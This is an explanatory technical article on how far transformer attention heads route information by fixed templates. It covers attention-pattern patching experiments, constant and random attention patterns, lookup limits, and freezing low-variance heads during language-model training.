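# How far attention heads route by fixed templates, and whether attention can be moved between models

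## What an attention head computes and what weight-independent routing means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its attention heads move information from one part of a text to another. Each head has one set of trained weights that determines where information moves from and to, and another that determines what information moves. In some heads, the first set produces almost the same pattern whatever the text is. A fixed template might work just as well in place of those weights and, unlike them, might also work in a different model.

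### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are usually whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. For each token the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's entry in a learned table, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can read what earlier layers wrote to it. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

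Each layer has two parts. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, and it is the only place where information passes between tokens. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, handles every token separately. In the original design, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per attention layer. GPT-2-small, a much-studied early language model, has 144 heads in total, and Mistral-7B, a mid-sized one, has 1,024.

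### The attention formula

Write the vectors of all n tokens as the rows of a matrix X. A head multiplies X by its query weights to get a matrix Q, by its key weights to get K, and by its value weights to get V. A fourth matrix, the output weights W_O, turns the result back into something the head can add to the residual stream. The whole computation is then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

head output = A V W_O

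For every pair of tokens, the product QKᵀ contains a score, the dot product of one token's query with the other token's key. Dot products grow with d, the number of entries in a query. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to train on. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by its row's total, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to one. In a language model, a mask first sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

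The table A is the attention pattern, which some papers call the attention map. Row i shows how much token i receives from each token. Row j of V W_O is what token j would send to a token that attends to it.

The attention pattern A multiplies from the left and mixes tokens with each other. The value and output weights multiply from the right and transform each token's vector in the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues conclude from this that where a head moves information from is "completely separable" from what it reads and how it writes the result. They also show that the outputs of a layer's heads add together. The usual description concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and summing. An experimenter can therefore alter one head's pattern without changing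 the rest of the layer's arithmetic.

### Three tokens, two patterns

Take the text "Dogs chase cats", with one token per word, and suppose that the value and output weights produce the vectors (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) for the three tokens. Suppose further that the third token's scores, after the division by √d, are 0.69, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the head adds

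0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) + 0.25 × (2, 2) = (2.5, 1)

to the third token's residual stream. Now throw the computed pattern away and put in a template by which every token draws only on the token before it. The first token has no predecessor and draws on itself.

| Token | What it sends | Computed weights | Output | Previous-token weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (4, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (4, 0) |
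| chase | (0, 2) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (2, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | (4, 0) |
| cats | (2, 2) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (2.5, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 2) |

The vectors in the second column are the same throughout, and only the mixing differs. The template can also stay fixed while the vectors change. If another verb stood in the middle and sent (5, 1), the same template would deliver (5, 1) to the third token.

The separation is exact within a single head but looser across layers, because later heads compute their queries and keys from a residual stream to which earlier heads have already written. Changing a pattern in an early layer therefore changes the patterns that later heads compute. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues avoid this by running the model once to record every head's pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the final scores are then a linear function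 of the input tokens.

### A patching experiment in looped transformers

The algebra guarantees that pattern and content can be separated, but only experiments can show whether a trained model behaves sensibly when they are. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using looped transformers, which pass the text through the same few layers several times.

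Their smaller model solves puzzles on graphs of ten nodes. The input lists arrows, each as a record with a source node and a destination node, and then names a start and a number of steps. The model loops six times to find the node eight steps along. A small trained linear layer then adjusts its internal state so that a seventh loop moves one step further. Consider two runs on different graphs:

- In run 1 the last step begins at node C, the graph has an arrow from C to D, and the answer is D.
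- In run 2 the last step begins at node A, the graph has an arrow from A to B, and the answer is B. This graph also has an arrow out of C, but it leads to E.

Wu and colleagues then copied activations from run 1 into run 2 at one selected head. When they copied only the attention pattern, the head combined run 1's routing with run 2's values. If a pattern carries only routing, the head should select the record for C, as in run 1, but read run 2's content there, and the model should answer E, which neither run gave by itself. When they copied the head's complete output, run 1's content came along too, so the answer should be D. The model answered E in 77.8% of cases after they copied the pattern alone, and D in 80.9% after they copied the complete output.

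They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, with sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and a question about who holds the letter after eight transfers. They patched sixteen heads in the fourth loop, on 256 pairs of prompts.

| Copied from run 1 into run 2 | Run 2's own answer | Run 1's answer | Rerouted answer (E) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
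| Patterns of the 16 heads | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Outputs of the 16 heads | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Patterns of 16 other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The zero in the second row is the most informative result. In 256 attempts, moving the pattern never carried over run 1's answer, although moving the same heads' outputs did so 240 times. The model kept its old answer on 37 prompts, which suggests that other routes still led to the old record.

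These percentages are not rates for heads in general. Wu and colleagues picked the heads for their effect on separate data, chose the three graph models partly for their step-by-step behaviour, and in the graph test scored only pairs where both unpatched runs had tracked the path correctly. The result is clear for heads that perform a lookup.

### Three kinds of head

Routing is which tokens send information to which, as set by the attention pattern, and does not include the information itself. A head's routing is weight-independent if it can be reproduced at run time without the head's query and key weights, using either a constant table or a rule that a program applies to the text. Heads differ in how far this is possible.

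A head is fixed-pattern if an experimenter can replace its pattern with a table that is the same for every input. The experimenter needs to know only the positions of the words to write this table. The previous-token template above is the standard example. Elhage and colleagues found a nearly fixed-pattern head in a one-layer model. The head attended either to the present token or to the one before it.

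In a rule-describable head, the pattern changes with the input, but a short explicit rule can compute it from the text. If a head always attends to the last full stop, for example, a constant table can't reproduce its pattern, because full stops fall in different places in different texts, but a few lines of code can find the full stop and fill in the weights. Real heads come close to this. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that deep heads of BERT, an older model in which tokens can also receive information from later tokens, attend heavily to full stops and commas. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists other types that a rule might capture, such as heads that attend to earlier pieces of the same word and heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the same token.

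The attention pattern of a content-dependent head depends on what the tokens mean in context, and neither a table nor a short rule reproduces it. The usual example is a head that fetches the value stored under a queried name. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls this retrieval by identity, as opposed to retrieval by position, in which a model would fetch, say, the third item on a list regardless of the name in the question.

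Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a hard version of this task. Their prompt states that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items of boxes S and R and a question about what Box R contains. A rule that finds "Box R" and copies the next noun would wrongly answer "rabbit". In Google's Gemma2-9B, Oh and Demberg found a group of heads that help to direct the retrieval. They took these heads' patterns from a second prompt, whose question called for the item in the first position, and patched them into the run on the original prompt. The logit of "rabbit", the first item in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control where the two prompts differed only in their objects, the patch raised the logit of the other prompt's object by just 0.26. So content-dependent heads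 show the same split between pattern and values as the lookup heads in Ouro, though their patterns are harder to obtain without the query and key weights.

The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp, because how short a rule must be is a matter of judgement. Even the box task would need only a short rule if every prompt had the form "Box R contains the rabbit" and nothing was ever swapped. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) also found that almost every head in Mistral-7B mixes several operations, which limits how well heads can be counted by kind.

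### What a replaced pattern leaves in place

Replacing a head's pattern with a fixed one makes only its routing weight-independent. The value and output weights still determine what the head carries and where in the residual stream the result goes. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) write the output of such a head as P V, where a constant table P replaces A, and the output weights are applied afterwards as usual. They remove the query and key weights of the replaced heads but continue to train the value and output weights. Because V still depends on the text, two different texts give different outputs under the same P.

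Where the template comes from also matters. Li and colleagues obtain P by running the partly trained model on sample texts and averaging each chosen head's patterns. The model then needs no query or key weights for that head at run time. But those weights produced the patterns, so success with an averaged template does not show that the model could have done without them from the start. Success with a template that a person writes in advance, such as "the previous token", is stronger evidence of that.

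An attention pattern is a candidate for moving between models because it is a table of attention weights from tokens to tokens and makes no reference to how a model encodes information in its residual stream. The weight matrices, however, fit only the encoding of the model they were trained in.

### Perplexity, and deletion as against replacement

Most experiments of this kind measure damage by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a test text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

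Perplexities from different test texts are not comparable, so researchers usually report the relative change, 100 × (new/old − 1). In one comparison by Li and colleagues, perplexity rose about 0.77%, from 23.862 to 24.045. A model could lose an important but rarely needed ability and still show such a small change, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most tokens do not depend on a lookup far back in the text.

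A small increase also means little unless it is compared with the effect of deleting the head. Deleting a head (also called pruning or zero-ablation) sets its whole output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Replacing its pattern keeps the head running with different routing. If deletion does no harm, the head was contributing little, and a template's success is not evidence that it captured the head's routing.

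Many heads may be in this position because of attention sinks. The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere. Oskin describes such heads putting it on a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is innocuous. Replacing such a head with a template that always points at the first token changes the output very little, and so does removing the head.

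In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) compared deleting heads with replacing the same heads' patterns, using short programs to compute the replacements from the text. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they changed were mostly sinks. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison during training. With half of the heads affected and the same amount of training text, perplexity rose by 2.495% when they replaced the patterns and by 3.033% when they pruned the same heads. But pruned models train faster, and they did better when the models were given equal training time instead of equal text.

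A wrong attention pattern can be much worse than no head. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after the first 5–10% of heads, far more than when heads were deleted. Oskin found similarly that, at the two layers he tested in Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than zeroing the head. The value and output weights still operate in such a head, so they write the content of the wrong tokens into the residual stream.

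## Models run on constant or random attention patterns

Researchers can test how much a model needs input-dependent routing by removing all of it and measuring what the model can still do. In an early, partial test, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer followed hand-written position rules, such as "the previous token". The models lost only about 0.4 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

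### PAPA: one average pattern per head

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took the routing out of finished language models. They worked with BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each came in a base size with 144 heads and a large size with 384. Their method, PAPA, gives each head a constant pattern. They ran the model over N unlabelled texts, recorded the pattern A that the head computed on each, and averaged these patterns entry by entry:

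C = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

If the third token gives the second a weight of 0.9 in one text and 0.5 in another, the entry in C is the average, 0.7. The table C then replaces the head's own pattern on every input.

The choice of texts hardly mattered, since scores moved by only about 0.01 when Hassid and colleagues computed the averages on an unrelated dataset. A change they made to the input format may have mattered more. These models add special tokens to the text, including a separator after each sentence, and many heads attend to them. Because sentences differ in length, the separator's position normally varies, so a constant table can't match it. Hassid and colleagues fixed the positions, always putting the final separator last and, in tasks with two sentences, the other one in the middle. This turned a head that attends to separators, which is rule-describable in ordinary use, into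 a fixed-pattern head. About 40% of the averaged tables put most of their weight on special tokens, so the change probably made the models look less dependent on their input than they are. About 90% of the tables also showed a diagonal band, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours.

To decide which heads to replace first, Hassid and colleagues mixed each head's own pattern with its average:

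B = λA + (1 − λ)C

Every head has its own λ, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Training adjusts the λs while the language model stays frozen. A head that ends with a small λ relies little on the input, and Hassid and colleagues replaced those heads first. They used the λs only for this ranking, and in the tests each head ran on either A or C. On one task, they compared this order with a random order, two layer-by-layer orders and the reverse ranking. The λ order reduced performance the least at every fraction of heads replaced, and the reverse ranking reduced it the most.

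Hassid and colleagues measured the damage by training probing classifiers on the original model and on the altered one, then comparing the scores. A probing classifier is a small network that learns to do a task from a frozen model's internal vectors. For tasks about individual words, the classifier received one token's vectors from all layers. For tasks about whole sentences, it first took a learned weighted average of the token vectors in each layer.

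Replacing every head's attention with its constant table lowered the score by 8% on average across the models and tasks. When only half the heads were replaced, the score barely fell, and BERT-base and DeBERTa-large improved slightly.

The models that started with the best scores lost the most when their attention patterns were held constant. Hassid and colleagues suggest that these models score better partly because they use input-dependent attention more. Six models from three families are weak evidence for a trend, and a model with a higher score also has more points to lose. But their RoBERTa results support the idea. The large version beat the base version on five of six tasks and tied on the other when it used its own patterns, but with constant patterns it scored no better than the base version on five of the six.

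### What the six tasks require

An average loss of 8% could mean that input-dependent attention does little, or that the tasks need little attention of any kind. Hassid and colleagues also ran RoBERTa-base with every head deleted, so that no information passed between tokens, and those results help distinguish the two explanations. The last column below, calculated from their rounded scores, gives the share of the drop in score from deletion that the constant tables prevented.

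| Task | Own patterns | Constant tables | All heads deleted | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Entailment between two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

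Deleting all 144 heads lowered scores by only 6% on part-of-speech tagging and paraphrase detection, and by 12% on sentiment classification. Most words have a usual part of speech, and a classifier that averages a review's word vectors can often tell whether the review is favourable. These tasks need little attention, so they can't show much dependence on it. On the paraphrase task, some of the models with constant patterns scored close to a classifier that always gives the more common answer.

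Recognising names, by contrast, does need information from other tokens, since deletion cut the score from 0.92 to 0.57. The constant tables restored nearly all of it. A name can usually be recognised from the words next to it, and a constant table can always give weight to those words. Even a table that Hassid and colleagues wrote in advance, with weights that shrink with distance, raised the score to 0.77. This is good evidence that fixed-pattern heads can be useful.

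The constant tables helped least with entailment, in which the model must compare a word in one sentence with its counterpart in the other, whose position changes from pair to pair. The score for grammatical acceptability also fell, by about a third. Hassid and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 20%, which fits their results only if they mean 0.20 on the score's own scale.

Performance also fell more on filling in missing words, the task that BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained on. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the base models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity became roughly three to four and a half times as high. Hassid and colleagues doubt that this task needs more attention than the others. They think the models had specialised in it and so adapted badly to the change. In support, they point to ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task, whose log perplexity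 rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, while the other models started at about 2. Even with its attention intact, it predicted missing words about as badly as the others did without theirs, so its score had less room to worsen.

### Random weights and random patterns

PAPA's constant tables come from trained query and key weights, and the models had learned everything else with input-dependent patterns in place. Li and colleagues switched some heads to constant patterns during training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, went further and took trained routing away before training began. They built small language models on the design of Meta's Llama and compared the standard version with two others:

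- In Frozen-QK, the query and key weights keep the random values they had at the start. Everything else trains as usual.
- In MixiT, each head has a random table in place of a computed pattern. The table is the same for every input and never changes. Each token keeps its own content and adds small random amounts, positive or negative, of the other tokens' content.

Frozen-QK and MixiT both use randomness in their attention, but only MixiT's routing is independent of the weights. Frozen-QK multiplies its random query and key weights by the token vectors, so its patterns change with the text. Training can also change the patterns by changing those vectors. Frozen-QK therefore needs its untrained query and key weights at run time.

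Dong and colleagues tuned each version separately for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Memorising random pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
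| Retrieving a value from a list of up to 30 pairs | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |

MixiT matched or beat the standard model on the first five tasks and failed on the last two. In the addition task, both numbers always have ten digits, so the units digits are always in the same two positions. A constant attention table can bring the digits together, and the feed-forward layers can then compute the sum. In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must output that key's value. The right pair can be anywhere in the list. The lists have one to 30 pairs, so picking a listed value at random would be right about 13% of the time, and MixiT was right 11% of the time.

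Memorising pairs also involves lookup, but from the weights rather than the text. In a harder version, with 262,144 pairs and smaller models, the standard model still recalled all of them, while Frozen-QK recalled 69% and MixiT 67%. The closeness of those last two scores suggests that, for facts learned in training, it made almost no difference whether the routing responded to the text. When Dong and colleagues trained the attention but froze the feed-forward layers, the model recalled only 19%. It had about half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored less per parameter.

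Dong and colleagues report that Frozen-QK comes surprisingly close to the standard model on ordinary text. Its log perplexity was 3.07 on Wikipedia articles, against 2.78 for the standard model, and 3.16 on educational web pages, against 3.05. These gaps look small because the scale is logarithmic. Again assuming natural logarithms, Frozen-QK's perplexity was 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on the web pages. MixiT's was 2.6 and 2.8 times the standard model's, respectively.

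### Induction heads with untrained query and key weights

Frozen-QK can do the retrieval task because it develops an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that such heads play a major part in in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

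The mechanism needs two layers. In one of the examples that Dong and colleagues show, token 83 is a key and token 256 is its value, and 83 appears again at the end as the question:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it. Token 256 receives information from 83, so its vector now also records which token it follows.
2. In the second layer, the final 83 attends to the token whose vector records that it follows an 83. That token is 256, and the head copies it as the answer.

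Only the first step is a fixed pattern, the previous-token template. The second depends on a match between tokens, and the match can occur anywhere.

In a standard model, training shapes the query and key weights for this match. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple structure in the weights of two-layer transformers that had learned to do this matching. The query and key weights of Frozen-QK stay random, so training has to find token vectors, and value and output weights, for which those random weights give the right pairs of tokens high scores. The accuracy of Frozen-QK began to fall at shorter list lengths than the standard model's.

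Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of attention with random query and key weights, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function on bounded input sequences if the output at each position doesn't depend on later tokens. The proof treats every head as a random feature, so a close approximation may need a very large number of heads. They don't prove that training would find such an approximation.

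Frozen-QK therefore provides little evidence about templates. It shows that a model can do without *trained* query and key weights, but the model still computes a new attention pattern for each text. The comparison with MixiT suggests that it couldn't retrieve anything without doing so.

### Why a constant pattern fails at lookup

Consider two inputs that differ only in the key at the end:

- red 4, blue 7, red (the answer is 4)
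- red 4, blue 7, blue (the answer is 7)

The mask stops the first four tokens from attending to later ones, so their vectors, and the information passed on from them, are the same in both runs. With a constant pattern, that information is also mixed in the same proportions at the last token, so the last token receives the same information about the list whether the question is "red" or "blue".

Without feed-forward layers this makes the task impossible. Let s be the model's score for 4 minus its score for 7, so that s should be positive when the answer is 4 and negative when it is 7. Because a constant pattern only adds up contributions, s is a sum of one number that depends on the list and one that depends on the question. Call the number for the list above a, and the number for the list "red 7, blue 4" a′. Call the numbers for the two questions r and b. The model is right in all four cases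 only if

a + r > 0 and a′ + b > 0, but a + b < 0 and a′ + r < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + a′ + r + b > 0, and adding the last two gives a + a′ + r + b < 0, so no numbers satisfy both.

Feed-forward layers can get around this limit because they can do more than add. If the last token's vector holds both the question and the complete list, a feed-forward layer can pick out the right entry. This is easy with two pairs, but the vector has to hold every entry that might be needed, whereas a content-dependent head needs to fetch only one.

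### How wide a model without lookup has to be

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, calculated how large a disadvantage this is. In their task, a key is a string of m entries, each +1 or −1, and the list contains each of the 2^m possible keys once. Each key has a value of +1 or −1. The input ends with one of the keys, and the model must output its value.

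One content-dependent head can do this with vectors of only m + 2 numbers: m for the key, one for the value and one for the answer. The head scores each item in the list by the dot product of its key with the key in the question, multiplied by a constant that Altabaa and colleagues set to ½ ln(3m). The dot product is m for the matching key and falls by 2 for each entry that differs. After the softmax, the matching item has at least 41% of the weight, and all the wrong items together have at most 17%. The rest goes to the question token itself, whose value is zero. The sign of the result is always correct because the matching item has more weight than all the wrong items combined.

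They compare this with uniform attention, where each token takes a plain average of itself and everything before it. The proof counts the messages that such a model can send to the last token:

1. With L = 2^m keys and two possible values for each, there are 2^L different lists.
2. Any two lists differ in the value of at least one key, and the question may be about that key. The model can be right every time only if every list produces a different message.
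3. The message consists of sums, one for each number in the value vectors of all heads and layers. If the model stores numbers with p bits, each sum over the list can take at most 2^(p+m) values.
4. A model with D layers, whose value vectors have d numbers in total per layer, can therefore send at most 2^(Dd(p+m)) messages. This must be at least 2^L, which gives

d ≥ 2^m / (D(p + m))

For keys of 20 entries, four layers and 16-bit numbers, d must be at least about 7,300, while the content-dependent head needs a width of only 22. Each further entry in the key almost doubles the minimum d and adds one to the width the content-dependent head needs.

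The proof covers only uniform attention. If a constant pattern has unequal weights, the sums could take more values, so the formula doesn't apply without changes. The second step still applies because it requires only that the pattern doesn't depend on the question.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on the task, with m from 2 to 6. Models with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy in every run. Models with uniform attention did well at m = 2 but fell to about 55% by m = 6, where guessing gives 50%. The width bound doesn't explain this failure. For 64 keys and four layers, the minimum width it sets is below 3 at any precision, and the larger models had a width of 256. A solution with uniform attention may well exist at that size that training didn't find, a possibility Altabaa and colleagues also mention. Models without content-dependent routing may therefore fail at lookup even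 when their width is far above the bound.

### Benchmarks and the few heads that do lookup

Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a failure. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters. In one version, they computed queries and keys from a fixed set of random vectors instead of the text, so the attention patterns were the same for every input. This version kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, but random guessing would already score 39.9% on average, so a good part of that 92% requires no understanding. On Wikipedia text, it predicted words far worse than a version with no attention, in which tokens exchanged no information. Its perplexity was about 300,000, compared with 993.5 for the version without attention.

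Xue and colleagues got much better results when they used constant patterns only in every second layer and ordinary attention in the rest. These mixed models often performed nearly as well as fully standard ones. This agrees with PAPA, where half the heads could use constant tables with almost no loss in performance as long as the other half kept their own patterns.

A model may not be able to lose just any half of its heads, because some can matter much more than others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a deletion test on models that had to learn artificial token sequences from the context alone. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Deleting the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little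 or no difference.

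## Freezing a quarter of the heads during language-model training

Hassid and colleagues gave constant attention patterns to finished models, and Dong and colleagues built them in before training. Li and colleagues introduced them partway through training. Their method, Selective Attention Freezing, trains a language model normally for a while, picks the heads whose attention patterns vary least from text to text, and fixes those patterns for the rest of training. This was meant to reduce the computation needed for training, because a frozen head doesn't require queries, keys or a softmax. The experiments also bear on why a head's attention pattern can be replaced with a template. The pattern may already have depended little on the text, or the rest of the model may adjust during further training to the loss of the head's text-dependent routing.

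### The procedure

Most of the experiments use a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads in 12 layers, which reads 4,096 tokens at a time. Its full training takes 5,000 updates on about 2.5 billion tokens of educational web pages. The standard version goes as follows:

1. Train the model normally for 2,500 updates.
2. Run it on 32 calibration texts and record every head's attention pattern on each text.
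3. Give each head a variance score, which measures how much its pattern differs between the texts.
4. Select the 36 heads with the lowest scores, a quarter of the total.
5. Average each selected head's patterns entry by entry, as PAPA does, and compress the average into two lists of numbers.
6. Remove the selected heads' query and key weights, install the compressed patterns and train for another 2,500 updates. All the remaining weights continue to learn.

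Steps 2 to 5 took about a minute in a run of about three hours.

### The variance score of two toy heads

Suppose there are N calibration texts of T tokens each. Write Aₙ for a head's pattern on text n and Ā for the average of its patterns. The variance score is

s = (‖A₁ − Ā‖² + … + ‖A_N − Ā‖²) / ((N − 1) T²)

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries in a table.

This example uses two heads and two texts of three tokens each. To keep the arithmetic short, only the third token's weights differ between the texts.

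| Head | Third token's weights, text 1 | Third token's weights, text 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 |
| Unsteady | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In each text, the steady head differs from its average by 0.05 in two entries, so the squared differences add up to 0.005 per text and 0.01 in total. Dividing by (2 − 1) × 3² = 9 gives a score of about 0.0011. The unsteady head differs from its average by 0.4 in two entries per text, so its squared differences add up to 0.64 in total and its score is about 0.071, which is 64 times as high.

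The variance score suits the template that replaces the head because it estimates the smallest expected squared error any constant table can achieve. For any constant table P, that error is the error of the head's true average pattern plus the squared distance between P and that average, so no constant table does better than the average. The score measures error only in the attention patterns, and even a small error there could do a lot of harm if the model depends on the pattern.

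### Two lists in place of a table

A full table for 4,096 tokens has almost 17 million entries. Li and colleagues approximate it with two lists of 4,096 numbers each. The list α has one number for each position in the text, and the list ρ has one for each distance between two tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

and each row is then scaled to sum to one. If α(1) = ln 5, ρ(1) = ln 2 and all other numbers are zero, the third token's weights are in the proportion 5 : 2 : 1, which gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. A large α(1) produces an attention sink on the first token, and a large ρ(1) produces the previous-token template.

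A head was eligible only if its compressed pattern stayed close to the average, and in one test 118 of the 144 heads qualified. Those heads could still use content, because averaging over 32 unrelated texts removes most of what was particular to each text. Even a head that looks up names could have an average that depends mainly on position. After further training, the compression changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

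### The cost of freezing heads midway

The table gives the rise in perplexity relative to a model that kept ordinary attention and trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model | Text length in tokens | 25% of heads frozen | 50% of heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
| 124 million parameters | 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |
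| 1 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.51% | 2.03% |

The figures for 4,096 tokens are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and their standard errors are below 0.1 percentage points. The larger model has 512 heads and was trained on 19.7 billion tokens, but with only one run per setting. In every row, doubling the number of frozen heads makes performance degrade between three and four times as much, as one would expect if the method freezes the easiest heads first.

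After extra training on three tasks, the larger model with a quarter of its heads frozen had an accuracy within 0.72 points of the ordinary model's on each. One of the tasks is uninformative because both models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give.

Freezing a quarter of the heads made later updates 1.056 times as fast in the small model and 1.068 times as fast in the large one. In the small model, the speedup didn't make up for the loss in quality. When Li and colleagues trained both versions for the same amount of time, the frozen version processed more text, but its perplexity was still 0.46% higher.

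### The same replacement after training has ended

The results above depend on when the replacement happens. Li and colleagues froze a quarter of the small model's heads at six points in training, choosing the heads and computing their patterns again each time.

| Training completed | Updates remaining | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,750 | 0.724% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 0.724% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.662% |
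| 60% | 2,000 | 0.711% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 0.936% |
| 100% | 0 | 8.168% |

These are single runs, so the small differences among the first four rows mean little. But in the last row, where no training followed the operation, performance dropped about twelve times as much as when the same operation took place halfway through training.

Freezing the 36 heads at their average patterns raised perplexity at once, by 2.7% a quarter of the way through training, about 5% at the midpoint and 8% at the end. If the heads' patterns had barely varied with the text, the averages would have been nearly the same as the real patterns, and freezing them would have had almost no effect at any time. Compression may account for part of the rise, since it also alters the patterns slightly. But the patterns that these heads computed for each text were evidently useful, and the model came to depend on them more as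 training went on.

Further training quickly repaired most of the damage. About 200 updates after the replacement 25% of the way through training, the model's training loss was 0.006 above the ordinary model's, making its perplexity about 0.6% higher. The gap was the same at the end of training, 3,550 updates later. After the replacement at 75%, the gap was 0.012 after 200 updates and 0.009 at the end.

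The heads affect one another, which helps explain why so much needed repair. When Li and colleagues froze one head at a time at the midpoint, without further training, perplexity rose by an average of 0.058% for the 36 lowest-scoring heads. Those increases add up to about 2%, but freezing all 36 together raised perplexity by 5%. A frozen head in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so errors can build up. Installing the frozen patterns in five groups, with training in between, gave no better result than installing them all at once.

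In another experiment, the model completed its 5,000 updates, had the routing of a quarter of its heads frozen, and then trained for 2,500 more. Its perplexity ended about 1.6% above that of an ordinary model with the same extra training. A finished model can therefore still adapt, though this one recovered less fully than models whose heads were frozen at the midpoint, which also had 2,500 updates left. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was much lower in the extra training. That may explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the finished model's greater dependence on the heads.

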